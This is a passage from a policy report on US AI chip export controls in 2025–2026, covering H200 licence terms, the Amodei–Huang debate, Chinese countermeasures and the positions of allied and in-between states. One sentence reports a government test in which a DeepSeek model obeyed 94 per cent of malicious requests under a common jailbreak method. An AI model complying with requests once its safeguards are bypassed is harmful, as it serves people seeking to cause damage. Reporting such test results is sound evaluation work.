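| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The figures for the H200 and MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, exceeds both ceilings, so applications to export it still face a presumption of denial. BIS addressed the weakness that the H20 had exposed by including memory speed, but set the ceiling well above the H20. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. The ratio is 6.7 by TPP, but the H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast, so its advantage is much greater for training a model than for running one for a few users at a time.

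The seller has to meet a long list of conditions, and BIS can still refuse the licence. The main ones are:

- **American customers come first.** The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- **The volume has a cap.** The product's total exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
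- **The users must be civilian.** Military users and companies on the Entity List may neither receive the chips nor use them remotely.
- **The buyer must control access.** It has to check its customers, secure the building and disclose any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- **An American laboratory must test the chips.** It checks samples from every shipment and may have no financial stake in the sale.

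BIS can verify the test results and the American sales figures fairly easily. The conditions on users are harder to check, because the seller gets much of its information from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it cannot freely inspect data centres in China.

The 25 per cent fee takes the form of an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States for testing, where it owes a 25 per cent tariff on those that will not stay in the country. The administration exempted chips for American data centres. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so collecting the fee on import avoids an obvious legal challenge. A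 licence doesn't guarantee a sale, because Beijing can discourage Chinese companies from buying.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Before that, an exporter could generally ship an H100 to a Malaysian company without a licence, as long as no Chinese company or other forbidden user was behind the purchase. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will divert chips (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

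The requirement does not apply if the company the chips are for, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but a Malaysian, Japanese or German company building a data centre there needs one. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption applies only if the exporter reports the transaction to BIS. The exemption covers only the new country requirement, so an American company still needs a licence if its foreign data centre will rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies.

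BIS has a security reason for treating American companies differently, since it can investigate and punish them more easily than a new company in Singapore. The exemption also gives American cloud providers a commercial advantage in five growing markets. An established Japanese operator with a clean record has to apply for a licence, although it may be less likely to divert chips than a little-known American start-up.

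The new requirement names far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule and, unlike it, sets no national cap. A smuggler could respond by moving to an unlisted country. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

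## The American dispute: withhold chips, sell them, or control less

In January 2026 the Trump administration opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200, and in November it restricted the rental of such chips abroad. Each decision had strong supporters in Washington, and the disagreement does not follow party lines. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that American companies should be free to sell older generations of their technology abroad if the government permits it. Katie Britt, a Republican senator, called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Huang's most powerful supporter, President Trump, is also a Republican. Huang had resigned in November over a personal scandal, and Nvidia's board reinstated him the day after Trump publicly called for it (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after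 unanimous vote*, 2026).

### The case for withholding chips

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of a strict ban. Others include John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and the Hudson Institute, two Washington think tanks. Their argument needs five premises:

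1. Computing power largely determines who builds the best AI.
2. The best AI will soon bring decisive military and economic power.
3. The Chinese government would use that power more dangerously than the United States and its allies would.
4. The allies control the supply of advanced chips, and China cannot replace it in time.
5. Governments can keep most of those chips away from Chinese developers.

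Amodei defended the first premise in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap models led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gives a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. A simple formula fits these figures:

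share of tasks solved = 20% × (1 + log₁₀ of the training cost in millions of dollars)

Suppose a Chinese developer can spend $10 million on training and an American one $100 million, and their models score 40 and 60 per cent on a test. If both adopt a new method that makes training twice as efficient, their budgets go as far as $20 million and $200 million did before. The scores rise to 46 and 66 per cent, so the gap is still 20 points. Amodei therefore expects companies to spend any savings on better models rather than buy fewer chips.

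The result changes if only the Chinese developer has the new method. That developer then scores 46 per cent against 60. A secret method that made training ten times as efficient would close the gap. Amodei says discoveries of that size occur from time to time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, replies that finding better methods also takes chips, because researchers have to run many experiments.

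In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to weapons research and another 10 million to military strategy. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But in its paper, Anthropic hopes the controls will secure a lead of only 12 to 24 months, which is smaller than the one in his comparison. A more immediate example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

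The third premise concerns the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic argues that dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the population, and that AI could do much of this work. Amodei says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. A ban on dual-use chips restricts both, and Chinese hospitals could not use Anthropic's models instead because the company bars access from China. According to Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, it also bars companies elsewhere in which Chinese firms hold a majority stake.

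Supporters of a ban concentrate on chips because they see few other ways to slow China down. Anthropic acknowledges that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. Testimony published by FDD (2026) calls the shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States.

Opponents object that a ban gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its large semiconductor programmes years before the controls. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Xi Jinping called in October 2025 for "extraordinary measures" in semiconductors and that Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for the industry that December (Pottinger, 2026). The older programmes show that China already wanted its own chips. But the new money came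 after three years of controls, so it could equally suggest that the ban made Beijing try harder.

Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny both to adversaries. Other countries could join the group by meeting its standards. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, presents export controls as a way to protect America's economic advantages as well as its security.

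### The case for selling them

Huang agrees that America must lead in AI. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, says that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He therefore accepts that computing power matters, and his dispute with Amodei is mostly about what happens when Nvidia sells China chips that are no longer its best. His case depends on the following premises:

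- Chinese developers will buy American chips if both governments let them.
- Developers who start with American chips and software tend to stay with them.
- Money that Chinese customers cannot spend on Nvidia goes to Huawei, which uses it to improve its chips and eventually to export them.
- The chips on sale are weak enough, or few enough, to leave the United States ahead.

The second premise has a good technical basis. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A company that moves to Huawei has to rewrite parts of its code, retest everything and solve problems that Nvidia's engineers solved years ago. But each company that switches finds errors and publishes tools, which makes the switch easier for the next one. Huang says about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and he told an interviewer it was "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI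 on American technology" (Fortune, 2025).

In remarks prepared for House committees on 1 December, Huang warned that a ban could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build scale and standards, and that America must not repeat its "mistake" with 5G, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The comparison with Huawei's success in telecoms is only partly convincing, because American companies had largely stopped making base stations before 5G, while Nvidia leads the market for AI chips. Huang is worried about a later stage, when Huawei has satisfied its Chinese customers and can offer cheap AI systems abroad.

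Huang told one interviewer that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero and that the policy had "largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). In May 2026 he said the controls had pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia's lost share does not show how much Huawei's sales grew, because Chinese developers may have fewer chips overall. Chinese restrictions also prevented Nvidia from selling all the H200s for which it had American licences, EconoTimes reports. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026, although it still had permission.

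David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, similarly argued that Nvidia should compete for Chinese customers by selling less capable chips, so that Huawei would not have the whole market. In August 2026 he wrote that Amodei considers the most advanced AI "too powerful to distribute" (Fortune, 2026), which is a fair description of their disagreement. Sacks treats AI largely as an industry that a country wins by getting everyone to use its products. Amodei rejects the aim of spreading the American "technology stack" (the chips and the software that runs on them) because he thinks AI may matter more than nuclear weapons. In January 2026 he compared H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

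Huawei's progress also affects how much a sale would help China. If Huawei's chips were already as good as Nvidia's, refusing to sell the H200 would achieve little. A letter to the Commerce Secretary from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a report that White House officials believed Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The names give the number of processors in each system, so Huawei used more than five times as many:

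384 ÷ 72 = 5.3

Moolenaar replied that the right measure is China's total computing power, which remains far behind. He added that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea, not from Chinese factories (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*, 2025).

If China depended on American chips, Washington could also gain leverage by threatening to stop supplying them during a crisis. But Chinese leaders saw ZTE's main business stop within weeks of the 2018 denial order, so they have good reason to fund a domestic alternative even while Chinese companies buy from Nvidia. The leverage would last only as long as the Chinese chips were clearly worse.

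Both sides have money at stake. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need chips. In a statement on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei wrote that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal" (Anthropic). He also argued that banning American businesses from using such models would not prevent misuse, although a ban would have helped his company.

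### The case for narrower controls

Some critics accept a ban on supplying the Chinese military but think the present controls go much too far. They include university researchers, American makers of chipmaking tools, officials in allied countries and some people who work on AI safety. They are right only if the broader restrictions add little security beyond a narrow ban and do considerable harm to the United States or its partners.

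There is good evidence that export controls hurt American suppliers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American companies after Washington put export controls on their Chinese customers. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The researchers found no sign that these suppliers moved their supply chains to the United States or friendly countries.

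Lower sales can reduce spending on research. Suppose a toolmaker earns $10 billion a year, 30 per cent of it from China, and spends 15 per cent of its revenue on research. If it loses all its Chinese sales and keeps the same ratio, its research budget falls from $1.5 billion to $1.05 billion. A toolmaker cannot easily find another factory to replace a Chinese customer. The argument is weaker for Nvidia, because other customers want its chips. H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes.

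Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign student in an American university laboratory can count as an export to the student's country. The rules exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, but the university has to decide what qualifies, and a cautious one may keep Chinese students out of projects they could lawfully join.

If the United States claims broad jurisdiction over foreign products, allied companies may remove American parts from them, which would weaken the legal basis for later restrictions. Amodei's plan is vulnerable to this because his coalition needs the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to enforce controls willingly. Narrower rules might win more cooperation from these countries, but would also let China buy more.

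### Taiwan

Another objection is that a chip ban makes war more likely. TSMC produces nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims. As long as Chinese companies depend on TSMC, an invasion that destroyed its factories would hurt China as well as the United States. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that cutting China off from those chips weakens this deterrent, because China would have less to lose from TSMC's destruction while America would still lose its main supply. A government that accepted this argument could let China buy finished chips and restrict only the machines for making them.

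The ban might also affect the timing of a war. If Chinese leaders expected to fall further behind in AI each year, they might prefer to fight before the gap widened. If they expected their own factories to catch up, they would have a reason to wait.

This view faces serious objections. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and the military risk and the loss of foreign trade would probably weigh more heavily in any decision to invade. The ban is also incomplete, since many Chinese companies still buy phone processors and other ordinary chips from TSMC. Supporters of withholding chips add that better AI would strengthen China's armed forces, so selling chips could make an invasion more likely to succeed. Outsiders cannot reliably tell how much weight Chinese leaders give to TSMC.

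### Would a lead make AI safer?

People who fear accidents with advanced AI disagree about chip controls too. Some think the controls encourage both countries to hurry, while others think a clear American lead would leave time for safety work. When the newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could worry about a race and still favour export controls, he replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because his worry was a race between equally matched countries. Anthropic's paper argues that in a close race companies would skip safety tests to release models sooner, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

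Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. More safety means slower progress. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. At 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader chooses:

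safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The leader can slow down only so far before its rival finds it worthwhile to take more risk to overtake it, and a more hostile rival accepts more risk. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. But if enmity also doubles, to 1, the chance returns to 60 per cent.

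Export controls could increase both quantities, which is why the two safety arguments conflict. Nobody can measure either quantity well enough to calculate the net effect. In the model, the race also ends when one team wins, whereas Anthropic expects the competition to continue indefinitely.

A lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. Sacks opposed a federal AI regulator partly because it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", so competition with China can still be an argument against safety rules when America is ahead. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers would be worse. It cites a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent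 for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese safeguards are weaker, although laboratories may run tests they do not publish.

Control of chips could also make an international agreement easier to verify. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), point out that inspectors can detect and count large groups of chips, that governments can deny them to particular users, and that only a few companies make them. Suppose two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs and inspectors found 10,000 H100s at a site. At the chip's full 8-bit speed, the most computing the site could do in 90 days would be:

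10,000 chips × 1.979 quadrillion operations per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

No inspector could put a similar limit on what a team of researchers might invent.

A strict ban could make such counting harder, because smugglers hide their chips and China's own factories don't have to share their sales records. Legally sold chips are easier to trace. Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed technology to help locate its chips, but that not every customer or country would accept it. China would also have to agree to inspections. Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. But China might refuse a limit that kept it permanently in second place, and it might want access to chips in return for accepting one.

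### The disputed questions of fact

The sides differ partly over values, such as how much risk to accept in order to keep China behind. But people who want the same outcome can still disagree about chip controls, because they expect different answers to these questions:

| Question | Answer that favours withholding | Answer that favours selling or narrower controls |
|---|---|---|
| How far can better methods make up for a shortage of chips? | Not far, because rivals adopt them too | Far enough to keep Chinese models close |
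| Would a lead of one or two years bring decisive power? | Yes | No |
| Can governments keep most advanced chips and rented computing away from Chinese developers? | Yes, with better enforcement | No, or only by harming legitimate trade |
| Would Beijing support Huawei as strongly if Nvidia could sell freely? | Yes | No |
| Would Chinese developers stay with American technology if they could buy it? | Only until Huawei's was good enough | Yes, because switching is costly |
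| Do lost Chinese sales weaken American research? | Little, because other customers buy the products | Substantially |
| Does access to TSMC's chips make China less likely to attack Taiwan? | Little or not at all | Yes |
| Would American developers use a lead to take more care? | Yes | No, they would keep racing |

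## The positions of China and of the countries in between

Most participants in the American debate assume that the US government has the right to decide where technology of American origin can go. China rejects this, and several governments whose companies make or house the chips accept it only in part.

### Beijing's case

The Chinese government's fullest statement is a State Council white paper of April 2025, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces in English. In it, the government accuses Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security", citing mainly the spread of the controls since 2022 from particular chips to manufacturing and software. Xi Jinping said more bluntly in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

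American officials have given this reading some support. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Washington can reply that a lead in a dual-use technology is a matter of security, but that argument could justify restricting almost anything that helps China's economy, which is Beijing's complaint.

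Beijing also objects that the US applies its law to goods anywhere in the world, which the white paper calls "long-arm jurisdiction". (The paper wrongly dates the first American rule on US content in foreign goods to October 2023. Such rules are decades old, and that month BIS only added a zero threshold for certain lithography machines.) European governments made the same objection in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and Reagan dropped the measure within months.

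The white paper appeals to poorer countries by arguing that American controls sort the world into tiers and deny developing nations the right to advance. The AI Diffusion Rule, which had not yet been repealed when the paper was published, did sort countries into tiers. Beijing can cite the November 2026 licence requirement for five countries as a newer, narrower example.

Beijing has concluded that China must make its own advanced chips, as Xi told the Politburo in April 2025, and that it may respond to foreign restrictions with its own. Article 48 of its Export Control Law allows "reciprocal measures" against any country that abuses export controls to harm China.

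### China's blacklists and data rules

China built most of its tools for retaliation after 2019. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the system as partly an alignment with international standards and partly a means of economic coercion.

China created its unreliable entity list in September 2020 to punish foreign companies that act against its interests. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) can list a company that harms China's security or development interests, or that breaks off normal business with a Chinese firm in a discriminatory way. It can then bar the company from trading with China or investing there, deny its staff entry and fine it. The ministry may first give the company time to change its conduct. A supplier that drops Chinese customers to be safe under American rules therefore risks a Chinese penalty. In October 2025 the ministry listed TechInsights, a Canadian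 chip teardown firm that had published findings about Huawei's chips.

The export control list works more like the US Entity List. Exporters may not send dual-use goods to anyone on it. People in other countries may not pass on dual-use goods of Chinese origin to those listed either, according to the law firm CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026).

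On 22 June 2026 China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to ten American entities in response to the Pentagon's expansion of its 1260H list. MOFCOM (2026) described them all as "military-related enterprises" and said China had "no choice but to take countermeasures". Caixin's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to 10 U.S. Entities* (2026) says they include the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Both companies are trying to build a rare earth supply that does not depend on China, so the ban could also protect Beijing's leverage.

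The Chinese Finance Ministry also barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. A week later, MOFCOM added 20 Japanese entities to the export control list and put 20 more on a watch list. It has also listed 14 entities from the EU, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* (2026). The Pentagon's list has a similar effect to the Finance Ministry's ban because, as Arnold & Porter note, from 30 June 2027 the Pentagon may not buy goods or services that a listed company produced.

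China's data rules apply to transfers to any country, whereas the American rule on bulk data names six countries. Under provisions issued in March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. It also needs an assessment if it has sent abroad ordinary personal information on more than a million people, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000, since the start of the year. Smaller transfers usually need only a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest need neither. The white paper presents the provisions as a relaxation, since free trade zones can now list the data they restrict and let the rest leave. A Chinese developer that wants to train a model in Malaysia may therefore need both Beijing's approval to move the data and chips that Washington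 allows it to use.

### Rare earths and goods made abroad

China's controls on minerals have done more to change American policy than its blacklists have. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some in the strong magnets inside motors. Chip factories use some in "targets", blocks of material from which a machine knocks atoms to coat a wafer. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths.

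Since 4 April 2025 exporters have needed a licence to ship seven of the metals and related products. On 9 October, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, the ministry announced much wider controls. The most ambitious, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), extended Chinese law to foreign companies. They would need a Chinese licence to export magnets, targets and parts containing these magnets from one foreign country to another if:

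- Chinese rare earths on the control list made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value
- the maker had used Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling
- the item had originally come from China

Suppose a German company sells a €2,000 motor to a South Korean customer, and the magnet contains €2 worth of Chinese dysprosium:

€2 ÷ €2,000 = 0.1%

The German company would need a licence from Beijing, although neither party to the sale is Chinese. It would also have to give the customer a declaration that a further export might need a licence.

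The ministry would in principle refuse licences for foreign armed forces, companies on its control lists and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on licences for goods intended for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory with 256 or more layers, or the equipment to produce them. The same applied to goods for research on AI with potential military uses. Beijing could therefore have delayed supplies to TSMC, Samsung and their toolmakers.

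The law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) compares these provisions to the American rules on US content, foreign direct products and affiliates. The American threshold for foreign goods going to China is usually 25 per cent controlled US content, compared with China's 0.1 per cent, but it is zero for some chipmaking machines.

MOFCOM defended its controls as "an internationally common practice", according to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls* (2025). This is awkward because Beijing had condemned the American controls six months earlier. It can argue that a countermeasure is different from the measure that provoked it, but Notice 61 applied to every country, including those that had imposed no restrictions on China.

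### The truce

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China paused its October controls on 7 November, and BIS paused the Affiliates Rule on 10 November. The provisions of Notice 61 on foreign-made goods would have started on 1 December, so companies never had to follow them.

In September 2026 the two sides agreed to extend the arrangement until 10 January 2027, as Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports in the state newspaper Global Times. Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a Japanese guide to the rare earth controls, points out that China never suspended the licensing of April 2025. The main measures now stand as follows:

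| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese restrictions on 16 US entities on the export control list and 11 on the unreliable entity list | Suspended until 10 January 2027, though Chinese companies must still apply for approval |
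| China's near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's listing of ten US entities (June 2026) | In force |

The exchange gave Beijing good evidence that it could use its minerals to win relief from some American controls, but the published American commitments did not ease the limits on AI chips. Beijing has separately restricted imports of the H200, so China's leaders were not simply asking Washington to allow its sale.

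BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, testing the truce. The next day MOFCOM accused Washington of departing from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and warned that China would "take countermeasures" if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)).

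MOFCOM did not specify any countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Four days later, MOFCOM signed a notice extending the pause on its gallium ban, which the regional news site 广西新闻网 published (*商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施*, 2026). Beijing thus chose not to use one of its strongest trade measures immediately.

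Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The truce expires more than five weeks before then, so Beijing may have to decide whether to extend it without knowing how strictly BIS will treat these data centres.

### The Netherlands and Japan

Washington needed Japan's help as well as the Netherlands' to keep advanced chipmaking tools from China, because the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Nikon also make them. The three governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV.

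Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government presented its export controls as joining an American campaign. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that she wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve the country's technological leadership. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the Japanese measures did not target any particular country.

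The Netherlands and Japan also had a practical reason to adopt their own export controls. BIS exempts countries with acceptable controls from its rules on foreign-made tools, which leaves licensing decisions to the Dutch and Japanese governments. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to two older ASML models that the US had been licensing, so ASML now applies to the Dutch government for licences to export them.

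The Netherlands and Japan resist restrictions that go further than they think their own security requires, especially a ban on servicing machines already in China. China accounted for about 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024 and more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2024. When Washington pressed for limits on servicing, Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, called ASML's economic interests "extremely important".

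Japan also has reason to fear Chinese retaliation. China restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Asiatopro listed the restriction as still in force in September. The dispute was about Taiwan, not chips, but it showed Tokyo how Beijing could respond to further equipment controls.

### Nexperia

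The Netherlands also faced retaliation over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple transistors and diodes, many worth a few cents each, which car makers use by the hundred. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia on 29 September 2025.

The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, used a 1952 law on emergency supplies to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. The government cited "serious governance shortcomings" and a risk that know-how and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that American officials had told it in June that the chief executive would almost certainly have to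 go if Nexperia wanted an exemption. This doesn't prove that Washington dictated the decision, but Karremans must have known that it would please Washington.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its output to China for packaging. Car makers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. Beijing began to exempt civilian orders after the Trump–Xi meeting, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The European and Chinese parts of the company remained in dispute, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

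No advanced chips were involved. The Netherlands controls the industry's most important machine, but it could not quickly replace cheap parts that were finished in Dongguan. Their price, like that of gallium, was a poor guide to the damage that losing them could do.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When BIS announced that companies from most countries would need licences to bring advanced AI chips into the country, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

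Johari also wanted Washington to explain how licensing would work and which services data centres could still offer to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules properly without the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, and that it had asked Washington for those names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

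Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Washington, in its negotiations with Malaysia, wants chips that American companies make there to go only to the United States. (The BIS licence requirement instead covers advanced chips sent into Malaysia.) Anwar accepts Washington's condition for American companies, but said, "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold." He insists that companies from China and elsewhere stay free to invest in Malaysia and make chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

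Malaysia needs both American and Chinese investors. Google alone has a $15 billion project there, and China is Malaysia's largest trading partner. Anwar can keep the country open to Chinese data centre companies, but BIS decides whether they can get Nvidia chips. His position therefore protects Chinese factories in Malaysia much better than Chinese data centres.

Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not let businesses use Singapore to evade them. It is sensitive about the country's apparent importance to Nvidia. About a fifth of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue in the year to January 2026, or roughly $43 billion, came from Singapore, according to Asia Times. Many multinational companies pay from offices in Singapore for chips that go elsewhere. The government said that goods physically delivered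 to Singapore accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. In December 2025 Singapore joined Pax Silica, a group that Washington formed to secure supply chains for AI, but a year later BIS still put it under the five-country licence requirement.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and large state funds, and they want to become centres of AI computing. They have been more willing than Malaysia to offer Washington commitments in exchange for chips. G42, the main AI company in the Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

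In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

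The bargain gives the Gulf states more chips than they could get from Huawei. It also leaves them dependent on further American approvals, because AI data centres need new chips every few years. Washington takes a risk too, since it is helping to build very large computing centres under governments with close economic ties to China.

### Europe's dependence on American clouds

European governments have begun to ask whether Washington could use American cloud providers to obtain data or cut off services, as they already asked about Beijing and Huawei. American companies supply about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud computing. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order these companies to hand over data stored in Europe, and sanctions law lets the President forbid them to serve a named person or organisation.

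In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. In June a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

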